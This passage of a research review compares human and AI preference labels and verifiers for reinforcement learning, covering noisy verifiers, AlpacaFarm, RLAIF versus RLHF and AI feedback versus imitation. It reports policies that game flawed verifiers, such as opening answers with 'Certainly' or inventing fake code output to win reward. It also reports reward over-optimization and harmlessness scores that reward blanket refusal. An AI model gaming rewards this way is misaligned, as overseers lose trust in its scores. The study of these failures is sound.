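Reinforcement learning can tolerate a lot of random error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 simple programming problems with three tests each. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several answers to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They reversed all the test results for a group with probability $p$, making a new random draw each time the problem came up. A reversal turns the policy's update in the opposite direction, so the average update, before any limits on its size, is $1-2p$ times the correct one. Flips shrink the lead in a set of labels by the same factor.

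With accurate tests, the policies scored an average of 89.0 out of 100 on 90 new problems. The score was mainly the share of tests passed. Reversing up to 20% of the groups changed the average by less than 1 point, and reversing 30% lowered it by 2 points. The true losses could be somewhat larger, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

The same error rate lowered the score more when errors affected individual programs or test results than when they affected whole groups. In a comparison at 10%, the best score was 90.0 without errors, 89.1 with whole groups reversed, 86.4 with all the results of individual programs reversed, and 85.4 with individual test results reversed. The 86.4 and 85.4 figures come from only two training runs each. Errors in individual programs or test results can change which programs in a group look best, whereas group-level errors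 leave each group's order either intact or fully reversed.

A verifier can also err more often in one direction than the other. If it accepts a share $a$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $b$ of right ones, the factor becomes $1-a-b$. *Rate or Fate?*, which also trained a model on programming problems, tested this with five runs per setting. As Gupta and Joshi report its results, the policy solved 20.8% of problems after training with an accurate verifier. Even with random errors, the factor alone did not determine the result. At a factor of 0.3, the policy solved 16.0% if most of the errors were rejections of right programs and 14.6% if most were acceptances of wrong ones.

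Errors that follow a pattern can be much worse, because the policy may learn to cause them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can compute the right answer. They planted different errors in the verifier. The table shows the percentage of right answers on new sums after 500 training steps. Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%.

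| Planted error | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

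Wrongly rejecting a format did little harm, because the policy learned to avoid it. For example, when the verifier rejected everything in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly", progress stopped early, because a policy that begins every answer with this word gets the full reward whether or not its arithmetic is right. When the verifier accepted answers containing "python", the models learned to write imitation code and make up its output. The main experiments showed the same pattern when repeated with three random seeds.

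The verifier's errors were harmful partly because they were consistent. When the verifier accepted "python" answers only half the time, the policy did not exploit the error, and training went almost as well as with an accurate verifier. The error rate at the start of training was also a poor predictor of the final results. In another test, the researchers allowed errors in only one direction, which halved the range of nearly right answers that the verifier accepted. The verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but the final results were worse, especially for OLMo.

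Egashira and colleagues say random errors mostly delay training, but in a comparison with a fixed number of steps, a delay still lowers the final score. OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its right answers at random, and a team could mistake this drop for evidence against verifiers in general.

People's mistakes can enter a verifier through its reference answers. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 600 exercises from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the uncorrected exercises gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. A wrong reference answer gives the same wrong reward every time the problem appears, so sampling more answers to that problem does not remove the error.

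Zhu and Kang found similar damage in mathematics. Earlier researchers had reported that a model could learn almost as well from wrong reference answers as from right ones, but at least 16% of those "wrong" answers turned out to be right. After Zhu and Kang removed these, training on wrong answers to the remaining 12,769 problems gave a MATH-500 score 9 points lower than training on right answers. This does not contradict the findings of Plesner and colleagues, because their planted errors changed at random each time a problem came up, while these wrong answers stayed the same. Gaps in a set of program tests also persist throughout training, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies their effect.

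Two arms with the same error rate can have very different noise. A crowd of human labelers makes some mistakes that vary from person to person, while a verifier or a judge with a fixed prompt tends to repeat the same ones. To compare them, a team needs to know how often each source is wrong and whether its errors repeat on the same kinds of answer.

### The AlpacaFarm experiment

AlpacaFarm tested human and AI labels on the same prompts, with equal numbers of labels but different amounts of noise. Dubois and colleagues intended it as a cheap simulation of human feedback for testing training methods. They first trained LLaMA 7B to imitate 10,000 example answers. This supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model then wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and both people and AI models labeled the pairs. Reinforcement learning used a further 20,000 instructions without labels.

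The researchers chose 16 human labelers from 34 candidates on Amazon Mechanical Turk, taking those who agreed with them most often on a set of test questions. They later removed one worker and that worker's labels for agreeing with GPT-4 only about half the time, so an AI judge had a small influence on the human labels too.

The simulation used 13 AI labelers: five prompts for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. It flipped 25% of their labels at random. A second setup used a single GPT-4 prompt without flips. Consistency was measured by how often one verdict differed from the majority of three others from the same source. This happened 35% of the time for people, 43% for the noisy simulation and 10% for the single GPT-4 prompt.

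The researchers added the noise to reproduce over-optimization, a form of reward hacking in which the reward keeps rising after the answers start to get worse. With human labels, the policy's win rate rose at first and then fell as training pushed the reward higher. The noisy simulation gave the same pattern, but labels from a single GPT-4 prompt did not. A researcher who used only those labels might conclude that training could safely continue much longer than it can with human labels.

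Noise can have this effect because it makes the reward model's scores less accurate, which leaves more overrated answers for training to exploit. In the main comparison, each kind of labeler also evaluated the policies trained on its labels, so the lack of over-optimization with GPT-4 could partly reflect GPT-4's own judgments. A further test is more convincing because it varied only the share of flipped labels (0, 17.5, 25 or 35%). The researchers used each reward model to pick the best of a growing number of answers. Over-optimization grew stronger with the noise and first appeared at 25%. The researchers chose the 25% rate for this reason, so it is not a measurement of how often people make mistakes.

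Finally, crowdworkers compared the policies' answers to 805 instructions with answers from Davinci003.

| Policy | Win rate against Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| PPO, human labels | 55% |
| PPO, single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| SFT model, before reinforcement learning | 44% |
| PPO, noisy simulation | 43% |

Training on the noisy simulation brought no improvement over the SFT model, while training on the GPT-4 labels raised the win rate by 6 points. By the formula for near-tied answers, 10,000 labels with 25% flips are worth only about 2,500 clean ones, so noise probably explains part of the 7-point gap between the two policies. It may not explain all of it, because the noisy simulation also used ChatGPT and Davinci003 as labelers, and the researchers took its policy from step 40 of PPO, compared with step 30 for GPT-4. At 512 answers per step, that is about 20,500 reward queries for the noisy simulation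 and 15,400 for GPT-4.

Human labels did best although they were much less consistent than GPT-4's. This may be because random disagreements between people partly averaged out over 10,000 labels, while GPT-4's consistent differences from these people did not. The human-trained policy may also have learned the tastes of the people who later evaluated it, since Dubois and colleagues describe only one pool of crowdworkers for both labeling the training pairs and evaluating the policies. A fresh group of evaluators might have preferred it by less.

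The 5-point lead is also uncertain. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points if the errors are independent. These standard errors cover only chance variation in the evaluation. Training again with a different random seed could also change a policy's win rate, and the paper reports no repeated training runs for these arms. The KL penalty coefficient was 0.02 for PPO on human labels but 0.002 in the simulation, because the reward models' scores were on different scales.

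In Ivison and colleagues' comparison of datasets, AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 labels ranked slightly above its human labels, but the GPT-4 set had the advantage of being larger.

AlpacaFarm compared equal numbers of labels, so it does not show which source is the better value. The human labels cost $3,000, which would have paid for 250,000 labels from the 13 AI labelers without the added flips. Whether that many labels would have closed the gap depends on how much of it came from random error, which more labels can reduce, and how much came from differences between the AI labelers' preferences and the crowdworkers'.

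## AI judges more capable than the human labelers

In AlpacaFarm, people and GPT-4 labeled the same pairs of answers at about the same time. Other comparisons set a new AI judge against old, published human labels. Comparing a 2026 judge with the HH-RLHF labels from 2022 doesn't isolate the effect of replacing people with an AI, because the judge is also probably more knowledgeable than the crowdworkers were, follows different instructions, and judges the answers four years later.

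The date the labels were collected can affect the comparison, regardless of how capable the judge is. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe collecting HH-RLHF at Anthropic. They found smaller gaps between models than in an earlier test, and suggest that crowdworkers may have come to expect more after using better models. Facts also change, as in the question about South Africa's president. Because the HH-RLHF labels are public, a newer judge could have been trained on them, which would raise its agreement with them without making it a better judge.

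If a policy trained on the new judge's labels beats one trained on the older human labels, the team can ask people to relabel the same pairs using the judge's instructions. If the new human labels work as well as the judge's, the old ones did worse because of the particular labelers, how they labeled or when, and not because the labelers were human.

### What agreement with human labels can show

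Researchers usually test an AI judge by counting how often it picks the same answer from a pair as the human labelers. This is a good test only when the labelers are more accurate than the judge. If the labelers pick the better answer 75% of the time, a perfect judge agrees with them on 75% of the pairs, while a judge that makes exactly the same mistakes as they do agrees on 100%.

Let $h$ be the share of pairs that the labelers get right, $j$ the share that the judge gets right, and $a$ the share on which they agree. With two answers to choose from, $h$ and $a$ only limit $j$ to a range:

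$$|a+h-1| \;\le\; j \;\le\; 1-|a-h|$$

If the labelers are right 80% of the time and the judge agrees with them 78% of the time, the judge could be right on anywhere from 58% to 98% of the pairs. It reaches 98% if it is right on every pair the labelers got wrong, and 58% if it repeats all their mistakes and is also wrong on the 22% of pairs where it disagrees with them.

Settling the disagreements says more than counting them. Suppose that experts look at the disputed pairs, without knowing which choice was the judge's, and side with the judge on a share $q$ of them. If the experts are right, then:

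$$j-h=(1-a)(2q-1)$$

In the example, a $q$ of 60% would make the judge 4.4 points more accurate than the labelers.

Experts in theoretical physics have resolved some disagreements with a model in the model's favor. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations for which specialists had supplied solutions. Several of GPT-6 Astra's answers were initially marked wrong, but the specialists then rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. Once they corrected these errors, Astra's answers proved to be right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

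*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by experts. The grading had rejected a model's answers to 98 of them. The audit traced 86 of these rejections to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. Leaving out the 86 faulty questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 47% to 79%. An audit that starts from rejected answers tends to raise the model's score because it doesn't look for wrong answers that the grading accepted. But a wrong answer seldom matches a hard-to-guess number by chance, so this bias is probably small in *TheoPhysEval*.

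A preference between two pieces of writing can't be checked by redoing a calculation, and some disagreements about it may have no right answer. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) studied this problem with political texts, such as speeches that might contain moral rhetoric. The three researchers, who are PhD students, classified 100 texts for each of 14 earlier studies. Thirteen language models did the same, following the same written rules. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

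On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61. Alpha between the students and the models was 0.47 to 0.64, except for the oldest model, which scored lower. On the other seven tasks, the students' alpha fell to 0.28, and the models' agreement with them fell to between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also disagreed with students more often on texts that the students themselves disagreed about. On the seven more reliable tasks, the models matched the third student about 89% of the time when the other two agreed, but only 66% of the time when the other two disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a model's disagreement with a person does not necessarily mean the model is wrong. The students had no training or practice round, so a trained team would probably have agreed more often.

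What counts as an error also depends on the purpose of the labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes labels that extend the developers' own judgment, labels that serve as evidence about quality, and labels that count because the labelers have the authority to decide. An AI judge can be more accurate than people at the first two. Labels of the third kind work more like votes, so a judge can at best predict them, and its greater knowledge does not justify overriding them.

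### The design of *RLAIF vs. RLHF*

Lee and colleagues at Google ran the best-known direct comparison of human and AI labels. They trained policies for summarizing Reddit posts, for helpful dialogue and for harmless dialogue. The human labels for the summaries came from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). Those for the dialogues came from HH-RLHF, with more than 40,000 pairs for each dialogue task.

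Lee and colleagues kept the prompts and answers of these datasets and had an AI judge, PaLM 2 L, relabel the pairs. This removes the largest problem with the rankings of whole datasets. Both arms also started from the same policy, a version of the much smaller PaLM 2 XS, and trained it with the same algorithm, learning rate, number of passes and KL penalty. In both arms, the reward model was the same size as the policy.

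To label a pair of answers, the judge usually wrote out its reasoning first. The researchers then took the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" when naming the better answer, and averaged them over both orders of the pair.

People evaluated the finished policies. For summaries and helpful dialogue, they ranked several policies' answers to the same new prompt. For harmless dialogue, many answers were equally safe, so the evaluators marked each one separately as harmless or harmful. Three people assessed each set of answers.

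| Task | What people measured | Result | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | AI labels, wins over SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries | Human labels, wins over SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries | AI labels, wins over human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue | AI labels, wins over SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue | Human labels, wins over SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue | AI labels, wins over human labels | 52% | 50% |
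| Harmless dialogue | SFT, harmless answers | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue | Human labels, harmless answers | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless dialogue | AI labels, harmless answers | 88% | 91% |

The adjustment uses a statistical model of how evaluators' choices depended on length to estimate the result for answers of equal length. On summaries, it removes more than half of both policies' lead over the SFT model. The policies' summaries averaged 164 and 161 characters, compared with 132 for the SFT model. The comparison between AI and human labels changes little because the two policies' summaries were nearly the same length.

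The differences between the arms on summaries and helpfulness are not statistically significant, but this doesn't prove the arms are equal. With 500 prompts, for example, an observed win rate of 50% would be compatible with a true win rate from about 46% to 54%. The difference in harmlessness is significant.

Lee and colleagues also tried a weaker judge for the summaries, PaLM 2 XS, which is the same size as the policy. It agreed with the human labels only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 L. In 56% of pairs, it chose the same position after the two summaries were swapped, so its choice often depended on their order. Yet a policy trained on its labels still beat the SFT model 68% of the time, or 59% after adjusting for length.

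The small judge did better still when it scored the policy's answers directly during training. This policy beat the SFT model on 74% of summaries, or 65% after adjusting for length. On helpful dialogue it won 66% of the time, although there the policy started training from the same model that judged it. These results are at least as good as those from human labels, but people did not compare the two policies side by side, and the live judge gave many more ratings.

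### Advantages of the AI arm

Lee and colleagues used human labels that workers for other companies had produced one to three years earlier, so they could not change the conditions of that work. They could choose everything about the AI labels, and the appendices to their paper describe these choices in enough detail to estimate which arm each one helped.

**Judge size.** PaLM 2 L was much larger than the policy, which should favor the AI arm because it could learn from a more capable model. This advantage was modest on summaries. Replacing PaLM 2 L with PaLM 2 XS as the judge lowered the win rate over SFT from 71% to 68%, and both rates were 59% after adjusting for length. The dialogue experiments included no such test of AI labels.

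**Prompts for the judge.** The researchers tried 11 prompts on the summaries and 10 on each kind of dialogue, and chose the ones that agreed best with human labels on 3,000 to 4,000 training examples per task. The best prompts raised agreement from 76.1% to 78.0% on summaries, from 67.8% to 69.1% on helpfulness, and from 69.4% to 72.1% on harmlessness. The AI arm therefore used some human labels to bring the judge closer to human taste, which favors that arm because people also evaluated the policies.

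Changing the judge's prompt affected the result more than switching from human to AI labels did. Lee and colleagues trained two summarization policies with the same judge, using the plainest prompt for one and the best prompt for the other. Evaluators preferred the best-prompt policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. With the plainest prompt, the policy trained on AI labels might have lost to the one trained on human labels.

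Agreement also predicted the result poorly in these experiments. Switching to a small judge cut agreement by 15 points but hardly changed the win rate over SFT, while a better prompt raised agreement by only 2 points and produced a clear win. Reward model accuracy put the two prompts in the wrong order. The model trained on the plain prompt's labels matched people's choices on 77.9% of held-out pairs, compared with 74.2% for the model trained on the better prompt's labels.

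Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs where the human labeler had been confident. Such pairs are easier, so the judge's 78% agreement on summaries doesn't show that it was better than another person would have been, even though Stiennon and colleagues found lower agreement among people. Their labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

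**Probabilities as labels.** Human labelers picked the better answer in each pair, while the judge gave probabilities, such as 60% for one answer and 40% for the other. Suppose people would split 60 to 40 on a pair. A single human label would still count as a full win for one answer, and the average of 100 labels would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. An accurate probability from the judge gives the split without this noise, which favors the AI arm. The team could have removed the difference by rounding the judge's probabilities to 0 or 1. It could also have derived probabilities from the human labels, because Stiennon's labelers had recorded their confidence and the HH-RLHF workers had recorded the strength of their preference.

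**Reward models for summaries.** The AI arm's reward model started from the SFT model, and the human arm's from the original PaLM 2 XS. Each arm got the starting point that suited it better, measured by agreement with held-out human labels:

| Starting point | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 79.3% | 73.0% |
| SFT model | 78.7% | 74.2% |

If both arms had started from PaLM 2 XS, the AI arm would have lost 1.2 points of accuracy, and if both had started from the SFT model, the human arm would have lost 0.6. Using different starting models may have favored the AI arm very slightly, but even the direction is uncertain because the accuracy of these reward models predicted the quality of the policies so badly.

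**Choice of checkpoints.** For each policy, the researchers picked four checkpoints with high rewards and used an off-the-shelf language model to measure how often each one beat the SFT model. They then read a dozen examples before choosing a checkpoint. The screening model may have similar preferences to the AI judge, which would favor a good choice in the AI arm but steer the researchers away from the checkpoint people would have liked best in the human arm. Screening may also have ruled out checkpoints that had learned to exploit the human reward model. That would have helped the human arm by adding AI feedback to it, making the arms more alike and a tie more likely.

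Most of these differences favor the AI arm, yet it only tied with the human arm on summaries and helpfulness. For the labels-only question, the two ties therefore probably make the AI labels look somewhat better than they were. For the as-used question, most of the advantages are legitimate, because a developer can also choose a large judge, tune its prompt and keep its probabilities, all for about a tenth of the price of human labels. A current judge would be much more capable than PaLM 2 L, but human labels have also improved since 2022.

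Adding AI labels to the human labels did not improve the policy. A policy trained on both beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone in the same evaluation, and the difference was not significant. If the AI labels had contained much information about summary quality that the human labels lacked, the mixture should have done better.

### How people labeled harmlessness

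The 12-point lead in harmlessness is the only clear win for AI labels in the experiment, and it depends on unusual human labels. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke the model into harmful behavior. At each turn the worker saw two replies and chose the *more* harmful one, which then became part of the conversation. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which describes this kind of task in more detail, workers were told to get the model to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things".

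Like the crowdworkers, the judge had to choose the most harmful response, so the researchers had to reverse both sets of labels. The tasks differed in other ways. A worker in the middle of an attack had a reason to choose the reply that offered the best opening for the next message, even if the other reply was more harmful on its own. The judge had no attack to continue, and its prompt contained two worked examples, on embezzlement and ransomware, in which the reply that gave more help with the crime counted as the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues had largely let the crowdworkers decide what "harmful" meant.

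The evaluators had a third task, marking single answers as harmful or harmless. This was closer to the judge's task than to the crowdworkers', which probably favored the AI arm. The reward models' results fit this explanation. The model trained on human labels matched 72.1% of held-out crowdworker labels and the one trained on AI labels matched 69.7%, yet the model trained on AI labels produced the more harmless policy. The crowdworkers' labels and the evaluators' marks evidently measured different things.

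Bai and colleagues had seen a related problem in their own early policies, some of which recommended therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. Labels that mark the worse reply show a model what to avoid but not what a good answer to a dangerous request looks like, so a flat refusal is enough for a high score. The harmless rate in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* has the same weakness, because a policy that refused every request would score 100%. The AI-trained policy may have recognized harmful requests better, or it may have refused more often. The evaluators would also have had to rate how helpful the answers were to tell which.

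A cleaner test would be to give new human labelers the judge's prompt, including its two examples, and have them relabel some of the same pairs outside any attack. If a policy trained on their labels also reached 88%, the instructions would explain the gap.

### Crowdworkers, experts and instructions

The two human datasets in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* differ from each other almost as much as either differs from the AI labels. Stiennon and colleagues wanted labels that matched their own judgment, so they gave their labelers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and sent regular feedback. These steps were needed because researchers and labelers had often disagreed in an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). When each picked the best of four summaries, they chose the same one only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

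Bai and colleagues chose their crowdworkers for writing interesting conversations, not for label agreement. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. On a sample of 320 pairs, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. If the researchers had been right about every pair, a perfect judge would have matched only about 63% of the crowdworkers' labels. PaLM 2 L matched 69% of the helpfulness labels and 72% of the harmlessness labels, though not on the same 320 pairs.

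Bai and colleagues' reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' labels, scored 86% on a separate test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, where people had averaged 75%. Its worst errors were all failures of honesty, in which it rated a thorough but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. The crowdworkers did little fact-checking and often chose replies with links that didn't work, so the reward model may have learned this weakness from their labels.

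Experts can judge very differently from crowdworkers. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three language models rate 200 conversations in which one person supports another. The ratings covered 21 qualities, such as whether the supporter dismissed the other person's feelings. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical ratings, and penalizes large differences more than small ones.

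| Raters compared | Median agreement |
|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.58 |
| AI judge with the experts' median | 0.60 |
| Crowdworkers with the experts' median | 0.33 |

The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 qualities. Averaging several crowdworkers' ratings did not close the gap, which suggests shared errors or different standards rather than chance. Beating these crowdworkers would show that an AI judge was closer to the experts than they were, but a fourth expert might also be closer.

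The table does not show that the judge was as good as an expert, because the judge was compared with the median of three experts, while the experts were compared with one another individually. A median is steadier than one person's ratings, so it is easier to agree with. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from AI, gives the same warning about its own judges, whose agreement with the average of two experts was 0.63 to 0.72.

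Experts are not always the right standard either. For some of the conversations, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six of nine qualities, the crowdworkers came closer to these ratings than the experts did. Median agreement was 0.33 for the crowdworkers and 0.11 for the experts. The researchers point out that this may be because the crowdworkers and the people who had asked for support both rated generously. But if the aim is to train a policy whose users feel understood, the experts' greater knowledge may not make their labels better.

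Better instructions can change the labels even when the labelers stay the same. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one of their tasks with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. When the same three students classified the same texts again, their alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64, though seeing the texts a second time may have helped a little. Several newer models reached an agreement of 0.54 to 0.64 with the students, while two small models did worse with the longer rules. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), better instructions raised the rate of unanimous verdicts on correctness from 61% to 75%, even though the annotators were experts paid $250 an hour. If the AI judge gets a carefully tuned prompt and the human labelers get a single paragraph, researchers can therefore mistake the effect of the instructions for an effect of AI.

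Newer human datasets often use better-qualified people. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), labelers needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in other languages. Three to five people rated each pair, and the final label averaged the three ratings that agreed most. The researchers left pairs out of training if even those three ratings disagreed strongly. The labels are less noisy than those in HH-RLHF, but partly because the hard cases were removed. A fair test on such a dataset would apply the same filtering to an AI judge's labels.

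### Human labels made with AI help

People who label answers may consult an AI model, with or without permission. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30 to 40% of crowdworkers used language models for writing tasks. In a 2025 study, 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific reported using them for open-ended questions. The share could be lower for preference labels, because choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing, but workers would have a good reason to ask a model when the answers are technical and difficult.

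When labelers copy an AI's choices, the human and AI-judge arms of an experiment become more alike. Suppose that people and the judge disagree on 30% of the pairs, but a third of the "human" labels are copies of what the judge would have chosen. The two sets of labels will then differ on only 20% of the pairs. If the arms perform equally well, the team may conclude that an AI judge can replace people, even though some of the "human" labels were already an AI's choices. The copying can also raise the measured agreement between judge and labelers, here from 70% to 80%, and make the judge look better validated than it is.

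Letting labelers use AI openly can improve their labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that reward models learned more from people and AI models working together than from people working without AI help. The difference was largest on objective tasks, where a model with tools can check facts and calculations. On subjective tasks, AI help can make the labels worse. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers' labels moved toward the suggestions a language model showed them. No one has tested whether experts would resist such suggestions better.

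If the labelers use AI, the experiment compares an AI judge with a team of people and AI. This is a reasonable as-used comparison, since many developers now collect labels that way. For the labels-only question, the people have to work without AI. When Nakamura and colleagues tested 165 crowdworkers, they disabled copying and pasting and added checks for bots. The crowdworkers agreed with the PhD students less than the language models did. That result would be harder to interpret if many of the crowdworkers had asked a language model for the answers.

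## AI judges more capable than the model that wrote the demonstrations

Before reinforcement learning, a policy usually imitates example answers, called demonstrations, during SFT. For many open models, another AI model wrote the demonstrations, and it was often weaker than the model later used as the judge. If the policy improves after AI feedback, the judge's labels may be the reason. But the feedback may also have been the policy's first chance to learn from the stronger model, which the team could have given it more directly by having that model write the demonstrations.

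The AI judge can be more capable than the model that wrote the demonstrations even in a fair comparison of human and AI labels. If both arms start from the same SFT model, both inherit the effects of its weak demonstrations. But a developer who can use a strong model as a judge can usually also ask it for answers, so AI feedback needs to be compared with training on those answers as well as with human labels.

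Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*.

### Teacher, critic and evaluator

The researchers used strong language models in three roles. A teacher writes the answers that the policy imitates, a critic picks the better of two answers to provide AI feedback, and an evaluator grades the finished policies. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude acted as teachers, and GPT-4 and Claude as critics. The critic in each experiment was also the evaluator and used the same prompt for both roles.

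All arms used the same set of about 46,000 single-turn ShareGPT prompts, which GPT-3.5 had originally answered. The policies started from pretrained models in the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

In arms without feedback, Sharma and colleagues used all the prompts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the teacher's answers. They used only 10% of the prompts for SFT in arms with feedback and kept the other 90% for the feedback stage, because Llama 7B improved quickly with the first demonstrations and very little after that. For each feedback prompt, they paired an answer from the teacher with one from the policy, asked the critic to choose the better one, and trained the policy on the pairs with DPO.

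The table shows the pattern with GPT-4 as critic. The scores are win rates against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions.

| Demonstrations | Feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all prompts | None | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, other 90% | Over 10 points above the baseline for most models |
| GPT-4, all prompts | None | Equal to or better than GPT-3.5 demonstrations with feedback |
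| GPT-4, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, other 90% | Little or no better than GPT-4 demonstrations alone |

Llama 7B was the exception in the second row, with a much smaller gain. Experiments with Claude as critic gave similar results. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the improvements from AI feedback were "virtually entirely" due to using a weaker model as the teacher than as the critic.

The arms differed greatly in how much the policy could learn from GPT-4. With GPT-3.5 demonstrations and GPT-4 feedback, the policy was trained on no text written by GPT-4. For each prompt, it received only GPT-4's choice between two answers, which is at most one bit of information, while the policy that imitated GPT-4 received a whole answer.

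When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, it chose between its own answer and one from a much smaller model. It probably preferred its own most of the time, so its labels added little information beyond which model had written each answer. The two arms with GPT-4 demonstrations therefore used much the same training data. One imitated all of GPT-4's answers, while the other imitated a tenth of them and used the rest mainly as the preferred answers in comparison pairs.

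### Why imitation worked so well

Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with a bandit problem, in which a policy repeatedly picks one of 100 actions with fixed rewards. The actions stand for answers. A strong teacher mostly picks actions around the 80th percentile of reward, and a weak student picks actions around the 40th.

One policy imitated 500,000 of the teacher's actions. To train the other, the researchers sampled 500,000 pairs of the student's actions, labeled them using the true rewards, and fitted a reward model to the labels. They then calculated the policy that best balances this reward against KL divergence from the student, with $\beta$ set to 0.1.

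Feedback improved the student, but imitation gave a higher average reward. At this $\beta$, a reward higher by 1 multiplies an action's odds by about 22,000, so feedback could make even a rare good action common. But the reward model first has to learn that the action is good, and the student's pairs contained hardly any actions as good as the teacher's. Sharma and colleagues add that feedback might outperform imitation if the student sometimes picked actions above the 80th percentile.

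The illustration covers only part of the results. Both actions in each of its pairs came from the student, whereas in the real experiments the teacher wrote one of the two answers. When GPT-4 was the teacher, the pairs contained plenty of good answers, and feedback still added little.

The researchers also tested why Llama 7B had gained so little from GPT-4's feedback. Its answers might have made poor training pairs, or it might have been less able to learn from feedback. To find out which, they trained Llama 7B on the pairs made with Mistral 7B's answers, and Mistral 7B on those made with Llama 7B's. The table gives the win rates.

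| Policy | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Changing the pairs moved each policy by 2.6 points, which is close to what chance could produce, since each win rate has a standard error of 1.6 to 1.8 points. Mistral scored 23.5 points higher than Llama with either set of pairs. The pretrained model therefore seems to limit the result more than the pairs do, although the swap replaced only one of the two answers in each pair, and GPT-3.5 had written the other. A team that tests AI feedback on a single pretrained model could find a large gain or almost none, depending on the model.

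### Objections to the experiment

Sharma and colleagues expected that using one model as both critic and evaluator would favor AI feedback, because the policy trains on the same preferences that later determine its score. But a policy that imitates GPT-4 also learns to write like GPT-4, so imitation gets an advantage too if GPT-4 gives higher scores to its own style. The experiments with Claude can't rule this out, because Claude was also teacher, critic and evaluator. Ruling it out would require people or an unrelated model to compare the policies again.

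The training settings may also have favored imitation. The researchers tried three learning rates for SFT and kept the best checkpoint, but used a single learning rate and a single $\beta$ for DPO. The choice of feedback method also mattered. In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues started from Mistral 7B trained on GPT-3.5 demonstrations. DPO on GPT-4's feedback raised the win rate by 14.4 points, while PPO with a reward model fitted to the same pairs raised it by at most 3.4. They suspect that their limited computing budget held PPO back. GPT-4 demonstrations raised the win rate by about 20 points. The two feedback methods therefore differed by more than DPO and imitation did, so training on feedback might have matched imitation with better tuning.

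The experiment had no human arm, and Sharma and colleagues warn against applying its conclusion to RLHF. People often find it easier to recognize a good answer than to write one. A person paid to write demonstrations may write short answers, yet choose the longer and more detailed of two answers when comparing them. The policy can then learn something from human labels that human demonstrations leave out. Labels are also cheaper than demonstrations when people produce them, but with an AI model, comparing two answers can cost more than writing one because the model has to read both.

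### Later tests on better-trained models

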